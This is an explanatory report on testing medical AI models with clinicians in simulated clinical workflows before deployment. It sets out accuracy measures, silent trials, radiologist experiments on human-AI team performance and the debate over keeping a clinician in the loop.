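# Testing medical AI with clinicians in a simulated clinical workflow before deployment

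## What testing in a simulated clinical workflow is

Testing in a simulated clinical workflow means having clinicians try a medical AI model before any patient's care depends on it. They use the model on past or invented cases, in a setting that imitates the tools, information and order of their routine work, and their decisions do not affect patients. The aim is to observe the clinician and the model together, because a model that is accurate on stored data can still fail in use if clinicians overlook its output, distrust it, or follow it when it is wrong.

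Fujimori, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran a small test of this kind in Japan, reported in *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems*. Their model alerts doctors to possible aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery that can kill within hours and whose symptoms often resemble those of much milder problems. The team trained the model on data from 27,550 emergency patients at one hospital. It estimates the probability of a dissection from the complaint, history and vital signs as the doctor types them in. An alert appears when the estimate passes 9% or rises to more than four times the baseline risk, with a bar chart showing which entries raised or lowered the estimate. The model scored 0.901 on AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

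Fourteen doctors from two hospitals, eleven residents and three emergency physicians, then tried it. Each had an online session of about an hour and a half. After a short introduction, they used the working system on written cases composed by two emergency physicians on the research team. Some cases were typical of dissection and some were not. The doctors then filled in a questionnaire and had an interview of 40 to 60 minutes.

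All fourteen said the system would fit into their existing work, and ten found it easy to use and said it didn't interrupt their work. They rated it 4.07 out of 5 on average for usefulness in their job, but only 3.14 for helping them work faster. Six thought it unnecessary in typical cases, where a doctor would suspect a dissection anyway. Doctors with three or more years of experience expected to ignore those alerts and saw a risk of alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because there are too many. Two feared that an alert could bias the diagnosis. One noticed that the system slowed typing a little, but worried more about what would happen if it froze during a shift.

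Only a few doctors raised each of these worries, and a convenience sample of fourteen cannot show how common any of them is. Still, nobody could have inferred the worries from the figure of 0.901. A larger limitation is that Fujimori and colleagues collected opinions but did not score the doctors' diagnoses with and without the alert, so they could not tell whether the tool made anyone more accurate. Many other simulated tests do score decisions, which requires some standard measures.

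### The measures and the hospital systems

To score a decision, researchers compare it with a reference standard, an answer they take as correct, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of an expert panel. For suspected aortic dissection, *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* gives CT angiography, a scan of the arteries, as the gold standard.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both depend on the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it.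 A high AUROC therefore means that the model ranks patients well, but a hospital cannot tell from it how many alerts its doctors will get or how many of those will be right.

For that one also needs the prevalence, the share of cases in which the disease is present. The share of alerts that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

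For a rare disease, the share of alerts that are correct can be very low. *Time Is Aorta*, a review of AI for aortic dissection, describes a dataset of about 148,000 emergency records that contained 129 cases of acute aortic syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes dissection. A hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 116 of the 129 patients and about 14,800 of the others, or about 127 false alerts for every true one. On a test set in which half the cases have the disease, nine in ten of the same model's alerts would be correct. Accuracy can also be misleading. The researchers who used that dataset reported an accuracy of about 99%, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right in 99.9% of the records.

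*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of measure for this reason. It classes sensitivity, specificity and AUC as technical performance, and predictive values and calibration as clinical performance. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 9% of the patients it gives a 9% risk have the predicted outcome. Of the published frameworks for evaluating clinical AI that the paper reviewed, 31.8% included technical measures and 15.9% included clinical ones.

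Researchers can use most of these measures to assess either standalone performance or team performance. Standalone performance is how accurate the model's output is without a clinician. Team performance is how accurate the final decisions are when a clinician uses the model. Fujimori and colleagues reported standalone performance but did not measure team performance.

Clinicians use a model inside the software they already work with. The electronic health record holds a patient's notes, vital signs, laboratory results and orders. Scans are stored separately in the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Radiologists open them in an image viewer, where they can scroll through a scan, enlarge it and measure what it shows. A simulated workflow can copy these systems closely or loosely. The Japanese team put an imitation chart on a web page, and one resident saw no difference between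 it and a regular electronic record.

The copy needs to match the real software closely because where the output appears affects whether anyone uses it. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) found that 39% of the studies they reviewed had not fully integrated the tool into existing hospital systems, and that these tools had adoption problems more often. One of them predicts hospital admission from triage nurses' notes, and staff had to leave their usual workflow to see the result. A simulated test that showed the prediction beside the chart would have made that tool look better than it was.

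### How it differs from other tests

A simulated test is one of several ways a developer or hospital can evaluate a finished model. The simplest is a standalone test, in which researchers run the model on stored cases and compare its output with the reference standard. In a silent trial, they run it on live patient data but hide its output from the people giving care. In early live use, a few clinicians see the output and may act on it. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to the model or to usual care and compare the results.

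| Test | Are the patients live? | Do clinicians see the output? | Can it change care? | What can researchers measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | No, stored cases | No | No | Accuracy of the model alone |
| Simulated clinical workflow | No, past or invented cases | Yes | No | Team performance, response to right and wrong advice, time taken, usability |
| Silent trial | Yes | No | No | Accuracy on incoming data, missing inputs, technical faults, differences between local patient groups |
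| Early live use | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | Safety, errors, actual use, changes to the workflow |
| Randomized trial | Yes | Yes, in the group with the model | Yes | Effect on decisions and on patients' health, compared with usual care |

A standalone test can overstate how well a model will perform in a hospital. *TRIAGE*, a paper on how to report and assess clinical AI, lists some reasons: clinicians work under time pressure, with interruptions and incomplete information, and hospitals acquire their data under varying conditions. Researchers can reproduce some of these conditions in a simulation by setting a time limit, leaving a laboratory result out of the chart or interrupting the clinician. But they choose these problems in advance, and a real hospital will have others that nobody thought to include.

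Live use also shows effects that no simulation can. Saleem and colleagues describe an admission model whose accuracy fell from 83% to 74% after deployment, partly because the data had drifted from its training data. They also describe a tool for detecting heart attacks that shortened the time to treatment but did not significantly improve a combined measure of deaths, further heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure over the following year. A simulated test could have detected the faster recognition of heart attacks, but not the outcomes a year later, because it has no patients to follow.

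Researchers disagree about the main distinction between these tests. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, base it on whether patients are involved. They reserve "live" for evaluation in which decisions directly affect care, and their definition of "clinical" excludes simulations based on scenarios. By that definition, a simulated test is preclinical however realistic it is. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* bases the distinction on whether researchers ask people to respond to the tool, since only then can anyone judge how well the combination works. That groups the simulated test with live use, and the silent trial with the standalone test. The second distinction is more useful for learning what clinicians will do with a model's advice, but the first matters more for safety and for how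 much the result can prove about patients.

### The silent trial as the opposite case

A simulation includes the human response to the AI's output but not the real flow of data, while a silent trial does the reverse. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for the silent trial, and El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, classify such studies as "near-live".

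*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images to estimate whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery. The reference standard was whether surgeons eventually operated. On images held back from the original dataset, the model reached an AUROC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients' images while clinic staff treated those patients as usual, without seeing the predictions.

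On these 523 kidneys the AUROC fell to 0.50. The model called every kidney obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%. Most of the drop came from the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and they looked different even after identical cropping and normalization. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and differed in which kidney was obstructed, but adding age and side to the model had raised the AUROC only to 0.51. A retrained version later scored 0.91 on a further 711 kidneys.

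A simulated test would probably have missed this fault. Researchers can easily draw the cases for a simulation from the same files as the training data, and the clinicians would then have been judging a model that worked. In the silent trial, Kwong and colleagues discussed the tool with the clinic staff and found that a prediction took less than a minute to produce. But no clinician in the trial saw a prediction while making a treatment decision, so it remained unknown whether the surgeons would have operated sooner or overruled the model.

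The same limit applies to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which describes an AI system that a British hospital trust first ran in shadow mode, with its output hidden from radiologists and clinicians. Hiding the output removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, but also made it impossible to measure that bias.

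*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers conduct such trials, screening 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and including 75. The great majority reported AUC, predictive values and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the model's output against a reference standard established in the clinic where the model was running, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. There was comparatively little discussion of how clinicians and other affected people took part, or of how users interacted with the system. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov added that some of the trials relied on metrics with no clinical use. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet.

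Some of this neglect follows from the design, since clinicians can't react to output they never see. McCradden and colleagues, who lead an international project to write the missing guidance, argue that a silent trial can still test how a tool fits into the workflow, help choose the alert threshold and involve patients. Kwong and colleagues did some of this with their meetings and a questionnaire for families. But a hospital has to show its doctors wrong advice to learn how they will respond to it.

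### What the DECIDE-AI guideline asks of early live studies

DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers the next step, which is the first small-scale use on patients. It is a checklist of what researchers should report. Experts from 18 countries, 151 in all, helped write it, mostly by rating and commenting on proposed items in two rounds. Seventeen of the 27 items are specific to AI.

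Many of these items concern the clinicians. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained users, when in the workflow users consulted the model, and who made the final decision. They should also describe when and why users departed from the model's advice, and whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The checklist also covers errors and malfunctions, harm to patients, usability, and how users' performance changed with experience. A simulated test falls outside the guideline's formal scope, but its organizers could record nearly all of this except harm to patients.

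The experts disagreed about where such testing belongs. Several wanted it done before clinical use and reported separately. The group decided to keep it in the guideline because even thorough human factors testing beforehand will not reliably reveal every problem that arises in a live setting. This is a consensus judgement, not a measured result, but it sets a sensible limit on what to expect from a simulated test. The group considered users' trust in the model important but left it out because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it.

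Studies omit many of the checklist's items, at least in eye care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, and found that they reported on average 30.3% of the AI-specific items and 84.7% of the generic ones. The comparison is somewhat harsh because about half of the studies came out before the checklist did. The reviewers also counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if its patients had given informed consent, so some of the 19 may have had no clinician users to report on.

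### How rare the simulated step is

Most research on medical AI never reaches early live use. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cites a 2026 review of 4,667 studies, of which 88.2% were preclinical and 2.4% were randomized trials. Regulatory authorization does not guarantee clinical testing either. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues, who examined the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated three of them for clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial.

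Simulated tests put no patient at risk, but few have been done in emergency medicine. Saleem and colleagues searched for studies of AI decision support in emergency departments published up to February 2025 and found 20 that evaluated a tool. Eight tested it in live or prospective use, and seven tested it only on past records. Four asked clinicians for their views, two looked at a tool after deployment, and one used a simulation (a few studies fall into more than one group). The single simulation was the aortic dissection test by Fujimori and colleagues, which involved fourteen doctors and did not score their diagnoses.

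The true share is probably higher than one in twenty. The search returned only 194 records and was limited to work on implementation, so it could easily have missed simulated tests that go by another name. The most common of these is the reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of past cases, usually with and without the model. Radiologists have long used reader studies, and *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* is a reader study of aortic dissection.

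Published plans for bringing a model into practice also tend to leave out simulated testing. Kwong and colleagues divide the process into development, silent trial and clinical evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, sets out six stages, from tests on past data to monitoring after deployment. The study of how clinicians use and override the advice comes after the silent trial in that plan, and neither plan names a simulated step.

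## Why the clinician and the model are tested together

The safety argument for testing clinicians and a model together has four premises:

1. Harm to patients depends on the final decision, not on the model's output.
2. A model's standalone performance does not determine how clinicians respond to it.
3. Their response depends on the workflow in which they see the output.
4. A fault that researchers find in a simulation harms no patient.

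If all four claims are true, a hospital cannot judge a model's safety from its accuracy alone and should run a simulated test before using the model on patients. Each claim can be disputed, though, and researchers have tested the one about standalone performance in large experiments with radiologists.

### Harm and the final decision

A radiologist can prevent harm by reporting a tumor that the model overlooked, but can also lose the benefit of a correct alert by dismissing it. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) therefore propose asking whether the use of an AI is safe, rather than whether the AI itself is safe.

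A model can affect patients without changing how anyone reads a scan. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a tool that moves a scan to the top of the queue when it detects a blood clot in the lungs. The other scans then wait longer, including any with a clot that the tool missed. Alerts can also create work and legal risk for doctors who reject them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the specialist must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and may be liable if the tool was right.

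These effects still reach the patient through what staff do and when, so the premise holds if "decision" includes the order and timing of care. An experiment in which doctors read one case at a time cannot detect a delay to the next patient, so researchers need a simulated queue to measure it.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Clinicians over-rely on a model when they accept its advice and it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that is right. Researchers can count both once they have a reference standard. Automation bias, or giving a machine's advice too much weight, is one possible cause of over-reliance. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, associates this bias with time pressure and high workload. The agency also warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model is rarely wrong, and so miss its few mistakes.

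Clinicians can also treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is fine, which Karraz and Shahin (2026) call "AI omission trust" in *MDEF-AI*. They imagine a chest X-ray model that detects 95% of lung nodules. The hospital can make the radiologist record an independent opinion before seeing a flag, but when the model misses a nodule, no flag triggers that step. The radiologist may then look less carefully, and the hospital records the missed nodule as a human oversight.

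Karraz and Shahin present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. They probably overstate how hard the effect is to prevent, since a hospital could require clinicians to give an opinion on every scan before seeing the model's output, though this would take some extra time. But they are right that the usual focus on bad alerts is too narrow. A test also has to measure how often clinicians find what the model missed.

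### How a less accurate model can make a safer team

A patient who has the disease can get a correct final diagnosis in two ways. Either the model flags the disease and the clinician accepts the alert, or the model misses it and the clinician finds it anyway. Adding the two gives

team sensitivity = (model sensitivity × share of correct alerts accepted) + (model miss rate × share of misses caught),

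where the miss rate is 1 minus the model's sensitivity.

Here is an invented example with two models and 2,000 patients, all of whom have the disease:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model flags | 1,800 (90%) | 1,700 (85%) |
| Correct alerts that clinicians accept | 1,710 (95% of alerts) | 1,615 (95% of alerts) |
| Patients the model misses | 200 | 300 |
| Misses that clinicians catch | 60 (30% of misses) | 240 (80% of misses) |
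| Patients the team diagnoses | 1,770 (88.5%) | 1,855 (92.75%) |

Model B is less accurate than Model A, but the team using it is safer because it finds 85 more patients. Clinicians using Model A would have to catch 72.5% of its misses to find as many.

Clinicians might catch so many more of Model B's misses for at least two reasons. They may stop looking when they use Model A, perhaps because it displays a reassuring "no finding" message or has a very good reputation. The models may also differ in what they miss, with Model A missing only faint tumors that people also find hard to see and Model B missing some obvious ones. A developer would fix these problems in different ways, and neither problem is visible in the figures of 90% and 85%.

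The formula also shows how much a better model would help if clinicians' behavior stayed the same. Each extra percentage point of model sensitivity would raise team sensitivity by the share of correct alerts they accept minus the share of the model's misses they catch. That is 0.65 points for Model A's clinicians and 0.15 for Model B's. Even with a perfect model, team sensitivity would be 95%, because these clinicians reject one correct alert in twenty. Their behavior would probably change as the model improved, for better or worse.

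Sensitivity is not enough on its own, since a clinician who calls every scan abnormal will catch every miss. The matching formula for patients without the disease is

team specificity = (model specificity × share of correct all-clears accepted) + (false-alarm rate × share of false alerts rejected).

Researchers also need to know how the clinicians perform without the model. A radiologist who overlooks a tumor that the model missed might have overlooked it without the model too.

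### What the radiologist experiments found

The example shows that accuracy and safety can diverge, but not that they often do. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether doctors improve when they see the output of a model that outperforms most doctors. The results first appeared in 2023.

In one experiment, 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that provide remote readings to US hospitals, read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. The interface resembled the one radiologists normally use. The four conditions were the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to give its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference standard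 was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital.

Radiologists differ in skill and may remember cases they have seen before, so the team used three designs to compare the conditions fairly. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patient cases, 15 in each condition, and saw no case twice. Another 33 each read 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 each read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

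The model had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, they moved their own probabilities toward the model's, and the average gap shrank by 18.3%. But on average they became no more accurate, and they took about 4% longer. Only 48% of them improved. By contrast, seeing the clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

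The average conceals two opposite effects. The radiologists did better when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. More information should never harm someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They described each radiologist's final opinion as

log-odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading,

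where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to the reader's own information. In the version that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

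Giving good advice too little weight reduces its benefit, but that alone should not make decisions worse than having no advice. Decisions got worse because the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and takes it into account, and the model gives a probability of 40% based on the same shadow. Because 40% is well above the usual rate for the finding, the radiologist treats it as new evidence and raises the estimate, counting the shadow twice. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates after seeing it, while an ideal reader would have lowered theirs.

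In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested that developers could train a model to focus on information the human is not already using. Such a model might score lower by itself but work better with the human, as Model B does.

The size of the effect is now mostly of historical interest, because the model dates from 2019 and gave only a list of probabilities, without marking anything on the image. The result still matters because the model's makers could not have predicted it from the AUC.

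#### Who benefits, and what newer studies add

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) returns to whether a hospital can predict which radiologists will benefit from AI, a question Feiyang Yu and colleagues studied in 2024 using 140 of the same radiologists. Yu's team found that years of experience, chest specialization, previous use of AI tools and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. The quality of the advice did matter. When the model's probability was within 20 percentage points of the experts', the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points. Yu's team concluded that hospitals would need to measure each radiologist's response in a realistic simulation before deciding who should get the tool.

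Martin included all 227 radiologists and counted whether they were right or wrong on each of 15 findings. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. Both figures are high compared with the other results partly because most of the 15 findings are absent from most X-rays. After Martin accounted for how well radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy, less accurate radiologists gained more from AI. Those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more. This qualifies the earlier conclusion only slightly, because a typical difference between radiologists in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in improvement, and the link with confidence was not statistically significant in several subgroups.

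Experiments with newer models have had better results. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists had a balanced accuracy of 0.698 by themselves and 0.743 with a model. Eight improved, one did not change and two got slightly worse. The model alone scored 0.824, so using it closed just over a third of the gap between the radiologists and the model.

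*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that radiologists using its model scored higher than the model alone. Six radiologists assigned breast images to the standard categories, and the researchers scored them with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to common and rare categories. With the model's help, senior radiologists' scores rose from 51.10% to 54.97% and mid-level radiologists' scores from 46.07% to 56.43%, while the model alone scored 52.94%. The senior radiologists also cut their average reading time from 52 seconds to 24. Six radiologists are too few to show how typical these results are.

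So a model that outperforms most radiologists may give them no average benefit, some benefit, or enough that they outperform it. Accuracy helps, since very wrong predictions did the most damage, but it does not determine the result. A very accurate model narrows the range of possible results because it makes fewer errors for clinicians to catch or miss. But they can still reject its correct advice, as the 95% ceiling in the invented example shows.

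### How the workflow changes the response

The same clinician may respond differently to the same model in another setting. Karraz and Shahin cite one experiment in which poor recommendations swayed clinicians' treatment decisions, more so when the clinicians were under mental strain. In another, people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Kadem and Al-Khazraji point out in *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration* that such a rule may also add mental effort. A hospital could therefore change both accuracy and workload just by changing when the output appears.

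If clinicians' response to a model depends so much on the workflow, a result from a simulated workflow may be a poor guide to a real one, or to the same hospital two years later. This is a serious worry, because the lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found a change that an afternoon's simulation before launch could not have shown. The study tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in a large health system that introduced its tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate leveled off.

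It is also unclear whether the change was good. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started to defer to the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because they mostly compare the radiologists' reports with the tool's output, not with an independent reference standard. The vendor also improved the interface during the study. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

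A simulation is more reliable for comparing two workflows than for predicting a rate. For example, researchers can give two groups of clinicians the same cases, showing the model's output to one group before their first reading and to the other after it. The better order may well remain better even if both groups later trust the model more. Because a rate measured in one session describes clinicians who are new to the tool, researchers can also repeat the test after clinicians have used it for some months.

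### Finding faults without harming patients

Kadem and Al-Khazraji recommend using simulations to study clinicians and AI together without exposing patients to harm. Simulations also let researchers stage rare emergencies and plant errors, which no hospital could ethically do in live care.

Simulation can reveal faults without harming patients, but a hospital may wrongly assume a tool is safe if the test finds none. Participants know that nothing depends on their answers, and Kadem and Al-Khazraji acknowledge that current simulations struggle to reproduce trust between doctors and patients, institutional culture and emotional reactions. Testing also takes clinicians' time and delays patients' access to good tools.

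If clinicians repeatedly follow dangerous advice in a calm setting, the hospital has a strong reason to stop and fix something. If they don't, it still needs a silent trial and a small live study. The direct cost of the test is modest. Agarwal and colleagues paid about $10 for each patient a radiologist read, so having 20 radiologists each read 60 cases would cost about $12,000. Their participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same patients' X-rays, which suggests that the participants took the work seriously.

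### The case against "clinician in the loop"

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement often called "clinician in the loop". A guide for healthcare facilities titled *The EU AI Act* describes human oversight of high-risk systems as a legal obligation and says the people responsible must have the authority and means to switch a system off.

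Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this safeguard is flawed. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. The safeguard also requires them to check the output of systems whose reasoning they cannot inspect, and to decide whether each result suits the patient's medical, cultural and moral circumstances. There is little reason to think they can do this reliably. Yet the safeguard makes them the last check on safety, which shifts responsibility from the companies that build the systems to the doctors who use them.

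*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* notes that clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day and that most lack the statistical training to understand how a model works. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarizes a viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who say that review often becomes cursory approval. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes the clinician's check as a crutch that lets manufacturers pass risk on to users.

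If clinicians cannot catch a model's errors, there may seem little point in a simulated test of how well they do it. The test might even make matters worse. A manufacturer could report that clinicians caught 80% of the errors and use that to justify leaving the model's remaining errors for them to catch, even though the figure came from rested volunteers with nothing else to do.

But the critique is mainly a prediction that, in terms of the formulas above, busy clinicians will catch few of the model's misses and reject few of its false alerts. A hospital can test that prediction in a simulation before it buys the tool. If the prediction is right, the hospital has grounds to demand a better model or a different display, or to decline the purchase. The critique is therefore a reason for testing, provided the test includes the overload. A study in which doctors read one case at a time in a quiet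 room leaves out the problem that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe.

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists with no time limit and no patients waiting gave the AI too little weight. This seems to contradict the picture of doctors who approve whatever the AI suggests, but the radiologists might have acted differently on a crowded shift.

Even a realistic test cannot settle who should be responsible. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who say that a clinician's judgment protects patients only if the clinician understands the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. Researchers can examine all of these in a simulation except authority, which is up to the hospital. A junior doctor who freely overrules the software in a test may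 not dare to do so in front of a senior colleague.

### Tools that act without a clinician

Another response to the critique is to take the clinician out of some decisions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which chest X-rays should go to a radiologist, to the AI, or to a radiologist with AI, to balance errors against the cost of radiologists' time. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases even when missed diagnoses were weighted extremely heavily, and in most of those cases the radiologist worked without the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar result in a fact-checking experiment. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the rest. Also showing them the AI's predictions brought almost no further benefit.

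Generative models have strengthened this case. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tasks do not cover all of clinical practice. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on a 2026 JAMA article by Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel, who argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse. Two of the three, a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company, have a business interest in the question, but the experimental results do not depend on them.

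According to Hardian Health, the vast majority of AI medical devices rely on a clinician to verify their output. If a tool instead makes the final decision, nobody accepts or rejects its advice, so team sensitivity is the same as the model's sensitivity. Standalone tests and silent trials then matter most, and much of the argument for testing with clinicians no longer applies.

Simulation is still useful when a tool automates only part of the work. Suppose a tool reports the clearly normal X-rays by itself and passes on the others. Radiologists would then see an unusually difficult and abnormal set of cases, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that this may change what they expect of the cases they receive. They might become more suspicious, or assume that the tool has already dealt with anything simple. A simulated worklist containing only the cases the tool passes on could show how radiologists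 respond, which measuring their accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases would not.

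## How a simulated test is built and scored

A simulated test can copy some parts of clinical work closely and others hardly at all, so it helps to ask which parts it copies and how well. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors beside a lifelike mannequin in a simulated ward, with a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor chose a dose of fluids and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and chose again after seeing an AI recommendation. The room was realistic, but the doctors had no time limit and a third of the recommendations were dangerous.

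### The parts of realism

Six parts of the clinical workflow matter most when testing medical AI: the interface, the case mix, the available information, time pressure and interruptions, colleagues, and consequences. Four common test settings can reproduce them to different degrees.

| | Written cases in a survey | Copy of an image viewer | Mock record system | Simulation suite with a mannequin |
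|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Text and answer boxes | Can match the real viewer closely | Can match real charts, orders and alerts | Real equipment, often with simplified software |
| Case mix | Many short cases, usually invented | Many real past scans | Past or invented patients, fewer per session | A handful of invented patients |
| Information | Only what the writer included | Full images, with or without the history | Notes and results that the clinician must search | Records, a physical examination and answers from staff |
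| Time pressure and interruptions | A time limit at most | A time limit and a queue of scans | Messages, alerts and several patients at once | Alarms, phone calls and a patient who gets worse |
| Colleagues | Described in the text | Usually absent | Reachable by message | Played by actors |
| Consequences | None | None, unless the software gives feedback | Later results can appear in the record | The mannequin can respond to treatment |

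Written cases probably distort information the most. The case writer has already selected the relevant findings, whereas a doctor on a ward has to notice them among many irrelevant ones. A tool that points out one abnormal blood result will look less useful in a survey that lists five results than in a record system that holds two hundred.

A simulation suite is well suited to studying how colleagues influence a doctor's decisions. In one of each doctor's six scenarios, Festor and colleagues had the nurse follow a script to challenge the doctor's decision about an unsafe recommendation up to three times. The same researcher always played the nurse and gave standardized answers to questions, so that variation among nurses would not affect comparisons between doctors.

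None of the settings reproduces real consequences. A mannequin's blood pressure can collapse after an overdose, but the doctor knows that nobody has been hurt.

Physical realism also takes time. Festor and colleagues collected 228 decisions in sessions of about an hour, while the largest of the chest X-ray designs described earlier produced 9,540 readings. A developer should therefore focus on simulating the parts of the workflow where its own tool could fail. A mannequin adds nothing to a test of X-ray software, but a delayed or badly ordered queue of scans might reveal a lot. For a dosing tool that doctors use at the bedside, the monitor and the nurse matter more.

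### Users, cases and the control condition

The design starts with who will use the tool, on which patients and for which decision. Festor and colleagues accepted only practicing doctors who had spent at least two months in an adult intensive care unit and had worked in one within the past six months. If a hospital tests a tool on specialists and then gives it to residents on night shifts, it won't know how well the residents catch the tool's errors. Volunteers can also differ from their colleagues in less obvious ways. About a fifth of the 38 doctors in the study had experience of AI research, probably a larger share than in an ordinary unit.

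Researchers then choose past cases, which contain the gaps and oddities of real data, or invent cases to control exactly what the clinician knows. The cases must not come from the model's training data, or its advice will be better than it would be on new patients. Researchers also tend to include a far higher proportion of patients with disease than a clinic would see, which can change how clinicians interpret cases.

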